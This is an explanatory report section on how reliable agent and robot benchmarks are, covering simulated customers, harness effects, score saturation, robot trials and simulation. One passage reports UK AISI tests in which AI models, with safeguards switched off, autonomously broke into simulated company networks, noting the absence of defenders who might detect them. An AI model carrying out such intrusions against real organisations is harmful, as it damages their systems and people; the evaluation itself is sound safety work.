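Simulated customers let researchers run thousands of conversations without recruiting people, but the customer is also a language model and makes errors. In *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had two people review each of 200 conversations. The reviewers found customer errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. Most were harmless, but in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones, the customer made the task impossible, for instance by contradicting its own goal. If those rates held for other agents, a perfect agent would score only about 87% on the airline tasks and 88% on the retail ones.

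The team reduced the problem by giving the customer less freedom. In a new set of phone-support tasks, the customer has a simulated phone with buttons for actions such as turning off flight mode, and reports what the phone shows. The share of conversations in which the customer made a mistake fell to 16%, and in 6% a mistake ruined the task. The new tasks also test whether the agent can talk the customer through the repair. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled the phone itself.

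The model that plays the customer also affects the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore raise an agent's reported score by about nine points just by switching the customer model.

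The same team then tested the agent with real people. To select tasks, they ran each one five times with a simulated customer and chose 18, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but the rates differed much more at individual difficulty levels. The agent succeeded with real people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

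Some of this disagreement is probably chance. Five runs is a small sample, and tasks chosen because the agent scored zero on them would tend to score higher on a second try even with the same simulated customer. The gap between groups of real people is harder to dismiss, because they drew their tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test with one generic simulated customer would not have revealed this gap. Its size may be out of date because GPT-4o is an old model, but the method still has this weakness.

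### One model, several harnesses

To measure the effect of the harness, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 of its tasks. One harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in success, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%.

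The last figure sounds negligible, but it is a share of variance and needs converting into percentage points. A run either succeeds or fails, so its variance at success rate $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half. The typical deviations are then roughly

$$\sqrt{0.003 \times 0.25} \approx 0.027 \quad\text{for the harness, and}\quad \sqrt{0.027 \times 0.25} \approx 0.082 \quad\text{for the model,}$$

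or about 3 and 8 percentage points. The model mattered more. Yet *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) observes that papers present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances, and a change of harness could produce a gain of that size.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, similarly found that changing the harness around the same model moved the success rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. The harness had a far bigger effect on how many tokens (short pieces of words) the model processed, which largely determines the bill. The number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

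Other comparisons have found larger effects on success. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on software-repair tasks, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models in four harnesses on τ-bench. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Starace that tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA.

| Test | Model | Gap between best and worst harness | Reported in |
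|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 points (33.6% to 53.6%) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Software repair | Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 4.4 points (73.2% to 77.6%) | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5 points (45.9% to 55.4%) | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
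| τ-bench retail | GPT-4o | 26.7 points | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
| GAIA | Most affected of five models | 28 points | *Mingbird* |

The τ-bench figure is the least reliable. It comes from 15 tasks per harness, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks, and results varied by about two tasks between runs by chance. The first two rows suggest that stronger models depend less on the harness, although the second row mixes two models. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly ten points higher on the harder test in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, than in the standardised one.

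Harnesses can also change which model ranks highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.151 for the web-browsing test Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.004 to 0.577. A plausible reason for the gap is that a browsing harness controls how much of each page the model can see.

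A single standard harness would make scores easier to compare, but it wouldn't be neutral. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, ran four models in two harnesses and found that neither harness was consistently better. Researchers comparing models should therefore try several harnesses, while a company choosing an agent should test the exact combination of model and harness it plans to use.

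Harnesses and test rules also limit how long an agent can work. τ-bench stops a run after 30 agent actions, and many tests cap the number of tokens. AISI found that raising these caps changes measured capability and even how fast AI seems to be improving. The effect on a particular test is hard to predict. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens in the median failed run as in the median successful one, because failing agents kept going. A tight cap would mostly cut off runs that were going to fail anyway, but it would also stop some slow runs that would have succeeded.

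### Rising scores and replacement tests

According to Stanford HAI, the best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance. Agents also used to fail most tasks on three other benchmarks, but by early 2026 the best scores were 74.3% on WebArena, 77.3% on Terminal-Bench and 70.2% on τ-bench.

Even these headline figures are hard to apply to a different harness. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran GPT-5.5, a strong model from spring 2026, on 36 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks in the official harness. The model solved 21, or 58%. With so few tasks, the true rate could easily be 15 points higher, so the gap between 58% and 77.3% may come from the choice of tasks as well as from the harness.

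Developers have responded with harder versions. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% and takes about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes. But OpenAI reported a score of 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol when it launched that model. Different settings might explain the 3.1-point difference, which is nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's lead.

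Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the older customer-service tasks and added banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant policy among 698 internal documents before acting on it. At launch, the best model succeeded on about 25% of the banking tasks, and on only 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, now lists a top score of 51.3%, for Qwen3.8 Max, with two other models within a point. That is roughly double the best score at launch, less than nine months earlier.

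τ³-Bench also added telephone calls, with background noise, accents, interruptions and poor connections. At launch, voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions, while the best text agents completed about 85%. Agents often misheard a name or an email address and could not get past the identity check. By May 2026, Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, reported that voice agents had closed most of their gap with text models that don't reason before answering. That is a lower bar than the 85%, but it was another fast improvement on a test that was only weeks old.

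### The UK's simulated company networks

AISI has had an even harder time keeping its tests difficult. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether an AI agent can break into them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and takes 32 steps to compromise. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

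AISI built a series of harder networks, and the hardest is Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it the first time AISI used the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

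The success rate went from zero to 100% with no useful range in between, so it already can't distinguish the two newer models, though time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Measuring partial progress might have given earlier warning, as it did on the smaller network, but a network with no planned route has no obvious list of steps to count.

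The result is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but it has two important limits. First, a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. Second, the network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to notice an intrusion and respond, whereas a model that spends 15 hours inside a real company's network might well be noticed. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

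AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, because better harnesses or larger budgets could improve them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the network's design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI plans to correct the setup error and test the models from both outside and inside the network. Until it does, their success rate from outside, the starting position AISI originally intended, remains unknown.

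## Trials on physical robots

Physical trials give the most direct evidence of what a robot can do, but they are slow and hard to repeat exactly. Researchers have tried several ways to make the results comparable, such as building identical tables and hiring full-time robot operators.

### One trial, step by step

In one *RoboColosseum* task (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm in a Shenzhen office has 20 seconds to place a mug on a coaster. Before a session of trials, an operator calibrates the robot by checking that the arm and cameras are positioned as the policy requires. The operator then places the mug upright on the table, within the arm's reach and away from the coaster.

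During the run, the policy receives images from three cameras along with the instruction, and sends target positions to the arm's joints. The operator watches and stops the run if the arm is about to damage itself or something nearby. Afterwards an evaluator scores the result: one point for lifting the mug, two for getting it to the coaster, three for setting it down partly on the coaster, and four for releasing it fully supported by the coaster. Only four points count as success. Then the operator puts the mug back and starts again.

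The team trained five VLAs on the same 100 demonstrations, then ran this task 25 times with each. $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used VLA, succeeded every time. G0.5 did not succeed in any run, although it earned 35% of the available points.

A small change in the set-up can make a policy fail. If a camera one metre from the mug tilts by one degree, the mug appears to shift by about 1.7 centimetres, which could be enough for the gripper to miss it.

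Wear and heat can also affect a robot's scores. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) ran nine consecutive evaluations of one policy on opening a drawer, with 50 runs in each, over about 11 hours. The first seven scores stayed within the range the researchers regard as normal, roughly 10% either way. After about eight hours the scores fell, apparently because the motors of the arm, which costs less than $3,500, had overheated. An equally good policy tested in the ninth hour would have scored lower. The researchers now rest the arm for 20 minutes every six hours.

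The effect of lighting and surroundings is easier to study in simulation, where researchers can change the scene without changing the robot. In the simulated half of *RoboDojo*, new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects together cut the average score of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 20.9 to 5.8 out of 100. The policy that did best in the standard scenes fell from 22.0 to 1.6. These scene changes are much larger than any a careful laboratory would miss, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of lighting from the rest. But when policies are this sensitive, testers have good reason to control whatever conditions they can.

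### The labour of resetting

Testing OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, against its competitors took more than 2,500 runs on four robot set-ups. Zhou and colleagues estimate that people spent over 100 hours resetting scenes, starting the policy and recording results, or about two and a half minutes per run.

Better tools can shorten resets. *RoboDojo*'s physical platform overlays a transparent image of the correct layout on the live camera image, and the operator moves the objects until the two match. Five people who tried this took 14 seconds on average to restore a scene with five objects. A whole trial took about 67 seconds on average, including the reset, and someone still has to be present throughout. The robot's movements probably take up most of that time.

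Tests of robots that move around a home are harder to scale up. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a contest its author helped run at Meta, in which robots had to find objects and carry them to another place. About 60 teams entered the simulated part, but the organisers briefly tested only three entries in a real apartment.

AutoEval, built by Zhou and colleagues, automates much of the operator's job. A vision-language model judges from the final camera image whether the task succeeded. To train it for a new task, the team collects about 1,000 example images in less than ten minutes. A separate policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, resets the scene. Other software keeps the arm inside a safe area, restarts failed motors, and messages a person if repeated resets don't work. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human effort.

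In one 24-hour test, AutoEval completed about 850 runs and needed human help three times. The researchers estimate that the test took three minutes of human time, compared with about 16 hours for running the same trials by hand. The three minutes exclude set-up and the time someone spent on call day and night, but the saving is still very large.

The scores were also close to those from human-run tests. Across six policies and five tasks, with 50 runs per policy on each task, the average correlation between the two was 0.942, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers then examined 50 runs of a task in which the robot puts a toy eggplant in a sink. In three of them, the reset failed and the software recorded a success that hadn't happened. Errors like these could add as much as six percentage points to a policy's score.

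AutoEval's treatment of motor failures may also inflate some policies' success rates. When the arm hits the scene hard enough to make a motor fail, the system discards the run and repeats it. That makes sense if the hardware is at fault, but if a policy often slams the arm into the sink, its success rate should reflect that.

The method covers only tabletop tasks so far. Resetting a whole room would require a robot that can find everything the tested policy moved and put it back, which may be as hard as the task being tested.

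### Identical kits

A benchmark can make scores comparable by specifying the whole set-up, so that any laboratory can build it. FurnitureBench (2023) did this for furniture assembly by prescribing the robot, workspace, objects and procedure. VLA-REPLICA (2026) does the same with the SO-101, a cheap single arm that many more laboratories can afford.

*UMI-Bench 1.0* shows how detailed such a specification can be. It fixes the size of the table and covers it with a board marked in five-centimetre squares, so that operators can place each object by its grid position. A reset image and a data file describe the starting layout of every run. The ten tasks, four for one arm and six for two, include stamping a card, folding trousers and picking cans off a turntable. Each policy gets 50 runs per task. Evaluators judge only the final stable state, so a cup that the robot places correctly and later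 knocks over earns no credit.

Kits remove many but not all differences between laboratories. Zhou and colleagues point out that policies are so sensitive to lighting, camera angles and the type of robot that groups struggle to reproduce each other's set-ups even with the same objects and hardware.

### Shared robots

Another solution is for everyone to share one set-up. The organisers keep the robots, and outside teams connect their policies over the internet. RoboChallenge opened this way in 2025 with 30 tabletop tasks, called Table30, and initially compared five policies. Contests have adopted the idea too. In the supermarket track of the AGIBOT World Challenge in June 2026, entrants' software remotely controlled real robots as they fetched and delivered items, according to The Robot Report's *AGIBOT holds World Challenge 2026 to see how AI models perform* (2026).

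*RoboDojo* offers remote access to three types of two-armed robot, with six tasks for each. The tasks include hanging mugs, plugging in a charger and storing an object in a safe. Each robot works on a white table inside a frame with black curtains and fixed lamps, and custom mounts hold the arms and cameras in place. Each policy gets ten runs per task, or 180 in all. The time limit is 1.5 times the 90th-percentile length of human demonstrations. Three evaluators score each video without knowing which policy it shows, and entrants can appeal.

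The organisers tested ten policies. The best, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed 12.8% of runs, while experienced people steering the same robots completed all of them. The hardware can do the tasks, so the failures come from the policies. One policy, DM0, never succeeded and often moved so erratically that staff had to watch it closely. The platform has an emergency stop for such cases. It cuts off the policy and slowly returns the robot to a safe position.

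To find out whether these scores are repeatable, the organisers tested three of the policies in three separate rounds, each covering all 18 tasks. The table gives the standard deviation between rounds, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. For comparison, it also gives the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. If a policy succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the runs are independent, this is

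$$\frac{1}{18}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{18}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{10}}$$

The calculation uses the success rates on the public leaderboard as estimates of $p_i$. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Policy | Overall success | Spread expected by chance | Observed spread, overall | Largest observed spread on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 12.8% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 23.1 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 7.2% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 17.3 |
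| GalaxeaVLA | 4.4% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 15.3 |

The overall scores varied no more than chance would predict, so they show no sign that sloppy resets or equipment changes added variation. But three rounds might be too few to reveal a small effect.

The overall figures are also low partly because the policies are weak, and a policy that always fails gets the same score every time. InternVLA-A1's success rate didn't change on 14 of the 18 tasks, and its leaderboard success rate was zero on all 14. By the same formula, a policy that succeeded half the time on every task would have a spread of about 3.7 points, so the 1.3-point maximum is a poor guide to how much the scores of better policies will vary.

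Scores on single tasks are much less stable, since each success in ten runs adds ten points. The spread of 23.1 points comes from the safe task. With ten runs per round, that spread is possible only if two rounds had the same number of successes and the third had four more or four fewer. Two developers who compared their policies on that task alone could easily mistake chance variation for a real improvement.

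### Comparing policies in pairs

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares two policies under the same conditions but lets those conditions differ between laboratories. It was set up at seven universities, all using the same type of robot, a Franka arm on a movable table.

An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only network addresses, so the policies' names stay hidden. The evaluator arranges whatever objects are available, writes an instruction, runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, then says which did better and why. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved more confidently.

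The standard way of turning such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each policy a strength, $\theta$, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, which gives a single ranking of all the policies. Suppose A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons. The best fit gives A a 75% chance of winning, so $\theta_A - \theta_B = \ln(30/10) \approx 1.10$. Suppose a third policy, C, has faced only B and lost two-thirds of the time, so $\theta_B - \theta_C = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Adding the differences gives $\theta_A - \theta_C \approx 1.79$, and the model predicts that A would beat C about 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

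The model ignores the task, which matters a lot when evaluators choose their own. If both policies can do a task easily, or neither can do it at all, the comparison reveals little about which is better. A policy might also be excellent with towels and poor with drawers. Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model by sorting comparisons into groups, labelled $t$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\bigl[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\bigr]$$

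Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, and $\psi_{A,t}$ allows A to be better or worse than usual on that group. The product is the chance that A succeeds and B fails. If A succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and B on 96%, A is the only one to succeed about 4% of the time. If they succeed on 60% and 40% of harder tasks, that figure is 36%. The computer estimates all these parameters from the preferences, without any description of the tasks.

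To check the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress, which brought the total to 4,284 runs. Rankings based on the pairs were closer to the full ranking from all these runs than was the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. But the comparison favours RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same scenes and evaluators and included the paired runs. The results better support the narrower claim that running two policies per task, instead of all seven, loses little information about their order. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking of these seven policies.

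### Trouble with volunteers

RoboArena depends on laboratories that test other people's policies. Each comparison they run earns evaluators a credit for one comparison involving their own policy. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, which cites a thread by Atreya, some teams often failed to complete their assigned comparisons. The article treats this as gaming the benchmark.

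Missing results can bias an evaluation unless they are missing at random. Even when policy names are hidden, a team may recognise its own policy from the way the robot moves, and could then abandon comparisons it is losing. If a policy would win half its comparisons, but its developers abandoned half of those it was losing, it would appear to win two-thirds of the time.

RoboArena's leaderboard now marks entries with few comparisons. One of them, a VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, was competing for first place when the article appeared. The markers show that an entry's position is uncertain, but they can't correct a biased selection of results. Atreya and colleagues had already acknowledged that they hadn't tested the system against evaluators who deliberately distort results.

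### RoboColosseum's paid operators

RoboColosseum also uses blinded pairs but pays people to run them. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators, who worked at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. In six weeks in September and October 2026, they made 5,699 comparisons, each on a task the evaluator proposed. The robots were the SO-101, the Franka arm, the two-armed Bimanual-YAM and the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid.

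The study tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The general-purpose models had no training on these robots and controlled them through tool calls, with at most 30 calls to the model per run. In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a VLA, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. Evaluators could probably tell the two kinds apart because the general-purpose models act much more slowly. That weakens the blinding, but the main ranking is based on whether each run succeeded, not which policy the evaluator preferred.

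None of the systems was reliable. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its runs on any of the six types of task, which included stacking and handling cloth. The success rate across all systems fell from 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

More data does not guarantee a reliable ranking. The researchers repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems for the Franka arm and the Bimanual-YAM, but only 59% for the SO-101. Random rankings would agree on half.

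The study also found that the ranking stabilizes as comparisons accumulate. About 1,100 comparisons were enough to match 90% of the final order, and choosing the most uncertain pairs to test next reduced the number needed to 400–500. But both figures are based on agreement with the full dataset, which includes the smaller samples, so agreement has to rise as the samples grow. Agreement with the full dataset is therefore a weaker check than the split between sites.

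A second part of the study used 20 fixed tasks, five per robot, including the mug and coaster. After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 84% of runs on the Franka arm and 93.6% on the Bimanual-YAM. GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, led on the SO-101 with 82.4%. No policy completed a run on the humanoid, where average progress ranged from 13% to 23%. Operators halted two sets of trials for safety, one of them after a single run, and the remaining runs counted as failures.

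The table shows how much each arrangement keeps constant.

| Test | What stays the same | Robot types | Tasks | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UMI-Bench 1.0* | Equipment and starting layouts | One-armed and two-armed set-ups | 10 | 50 runs per task |
| *RoboDojo* | Equipment and starting layouts | 3 | 18 | 10 runs per task |
| AutoEval | Equipment and scene | 1 | 5 | 50 runs per task |
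| RoboArena | Conditions within each pair | 1 | Evaluators choose | 612 comparisons |
| RoboColosseum, open tasks | Conditions within each pair | 4 | Evaluators choose | 5,699 comparisons |
| RoboColosseum, fixed tasks | Task and demonstrations | 4 | 20 | 25 runs per task |

### Fitting the policy to the kit

Once developers know the exact table, objects and layouts, they can raise a policy's score by tuning it to them, without making it more useful elsewhere. RoboColosseum's results suggest how large this effect might be. Its fixed tasks used demonstrations recorded at the test site with the same robot and surroundings, and some policies succeeded more than 80% of the time. In the open part, no policy succeeded more than 13% of the time on any type of task. The two parts used different tasks and differently trained versions of each policy, so familiarity with the set-up explains only some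 of the gap.

*RoboDojo* responds to this problem by also testing each entry on hidden layouts. The organisers reject an entry if its success rate on these differs significantly from its rate on the public layouts. This should catch a policy that has memorised where the bowls go, but it won't catch one that works only on a white table between black curtains, because the hidden layouts use the same platform. Developers who want an official ranking must also release the trained model and its code so that others can inspect them.

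*UMI-Bench 1.0* varies the objects as well as their positions. In its basket-stacking task, only 9 of the 50 runs combine familiar baskets with familiar positions, and it reports results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately. Developers can still prepare for the published kinds of variation, but a policy that handles new baskets in new places has learned something useful.

RoboArena doesn't fix the scene, so policies can't be tuned to it, but it does fix the robot, and all seven policies in its first study had trained on a large public dataset recorded with that robot. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that, because the test is so open, evaluators can't easily change one condition at a time. This makes it poorly suited to finding out whether a policy fails because of, say, the camera angle, and they recommend using it alongside smaller controlled tests.

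Testing on several robots can show whether results from one generalise, and the findings so far are discouraging. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the rankings on the fixed tasks agreed across their four robots, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.24. $\pi_{0.5}$ came first on two of the robots and fourth of five on the humanoid. Each robot had its own tasks, so differences between the robots' bodies may not be the main cause of the disagreement. Still, a policy's rank on one robot is weak evidence of how it would rank on a different robot with different tasks.

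## Simulation in place of physical trials

A simulator can reset a kitchen exactly and run many copies of it at once. A simulated robot can also fail repeatedly without breaking real glasses or overheating motors. The drawback is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical robot. Simulated scores can replace physical ones only if this gap is small, or at least similar for all the policies in a comparison.

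### What a simulator computes

A simulated mug usually has a detailed surface that the camera sees and a simpler shape that determines what the mug can touch. The simpler shape saves computation but may be too inaccurate for the task. If the software wraps the mug in the tightest shape that has no hollows, for example, the opening disappears and a spoon can't go in. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, describes splitting such objects into several pieces when a task depends on the hollow.

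The simulator then moves the scene forward in short time steps. At each step it calculates the forces from the robot's motors, finds which objects are touching, works out the contact forces and updates every position. After one or more of these steps it renders the camera images for the policy. If the steps are too long, the simulator can miss a collision. A gripper moving at one metre per second travels 1.7 centimetres in a sixtieth of a second, which is far enough to pass through a thin tray undetected. Software can reduce this problem by checking the path between steps, but this takes more computation.

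Contact is difficult to simulate even when the software detects it, because the result depends on properties that are hard to measure. In the simplest model of friction, two fingers can hold a mug of mass $m$ without slipping if

$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

where $F$ is the force from each finger, $\mu$ describes how well the surfaces grip each other, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram mug weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator assumes that $\mu$ is 0.5, each finger has to press with 2.9 newtons. If the real value is 0.3, each finger needs 4.9. A policy that presses with 4 newtons would lift the simulated mug every time and drop the real one every time.

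X2Real has more than 12,000 rigid tabletop objects, too many for a researcher to measure the friction of each one. Its software instead predicts each object's type of material from its appearance and category, then assigns typical friction values for that material.

Soft materials and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid mug, but a shirt can bend almost anywhere, so the simulator has to track many connected points. It may represent water as thousands of particles. Test designers often avoid these materials. RoboLab, a simulated test from the chip company NVIDIA, covers only rigid objects on tabletops and leaves out cloth, cables and bags, so its scores provide little evidence about whether a robot can handle laundry.

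Simulated cameras also tend to produce cleaner images than real ones, whose images suffer from blur, electronic noise and incorrect exposure. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, attribute the gap between simulation and reality to differences in contact, appearance and the way the environment moves. They cite performance drops as high as 24–30% when policies trained in simulation are run on physical robots.

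### Policies trained and tested in the same simulator

On RLBench, an older simulated test, researchers commonly use 18 tasks, with 100 training demonstrations of each. Stanford HAI reports that the best average success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% by January 2026, when a method called EquAct led. The previous leader had reached 86.8%. The policies have clearly improved at these tasks, but the tasks are short, and the policies are trained and tested in the same simulator. If that simulator models friction incorrectly, the policy learns the error without losing points for it.

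LIBERO is already saturated. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), some of the benchmark's top-scoring models had no earlier training on robot data, so LIBERO can no longer show what such training adds.

One reason for the high scores is that the test closely resembles the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, usually by too little to see. They moved the objects further and tested three models that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks. The success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero, while the newer $\pi_{0.5}$ still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

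The team's examples suggest that the models had largely memorised the movements. In one task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still fetched the bottle.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to LIBERO and tested ten models. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for four of the models.

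| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 95.2 |
| External camera moved | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 4.3 |
| Robot starts in a different pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 50.3 |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Lighting changed | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Background changed | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 80.0 |
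| Noise or blur added to images | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 25.3 |
| Objects moved or added | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 34.3 |

Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by an average of 62 percentage points, changing the robot's starting pose lowered it by 60, and changing the background lowered it by only 23. The changes also affected the ranking. $\pi_0$-FAST has the lowest standard score of the four models in the table but the highest when the camera is moved.

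Rewording the instructions lowered scores by 25 points on average, one of the smaller drops, largely because the models ignored the wording. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT's score on one group of tasks barely changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and success fell almost to zero because the models usually fetched the original object.

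A LIBERO policy that fails when the camera view changes could still be useful in a factory that bolts its camera in place. But objects in a home rarely stay within a few centimetres of where they were during training, so the failures with moved objects are more serious.

Newer models also do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one version of ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training for the changed scenes. OpenVLA-OFT's seven scores in the table average about 73%, although this average weights the kinds of change differently from ABot-M0's 80.03%.

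Even a good score on LIBERO-Plus may not require much generalisation. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a program that finds demonstrations similar to the current situation and repeats the actions that came next. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO runs without any policy training, and its score fell less on LIBERO-Plus than that of any other policy they tested. A policy whose score falls only slightly is robust to the particular changes in LIBERO-Plus, but it could still be staying close to its demonstrations.

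### Training on real data and testing in simulation

A different approach is to train a policy only on recordings from physical robots and then test it in a simulator. The simulator's quirks are less likely to inflate the policy's score because the policy can't learn them in training. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) develops this method for robot arms with SIMPLER, also called SimplerEnv.

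SIMPLER reproduces two common robot set-ups in simulation without trying to copy every detail. To match the robot's movements, it replays recorded commands in the simulator and adjusts the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper follows nearly the same path as the real one. To match the images, it places photographs of the real background behind the simulated scene and copies surface textures from photographs of real objects. SIMPLER reports a strong correlation between simulated and real performance in about 1,500 runs.

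They did not need the simulated success rate to equal the real one. A developer choosing between two policies mainly needs the simulator to rank them correctly, even if it scores both too low. Researchers commonly measure agreement with the *Pearson correlation*. If policy $i$ has a success rate of $R_i$ in reality and $S_i$ in simulation, and $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

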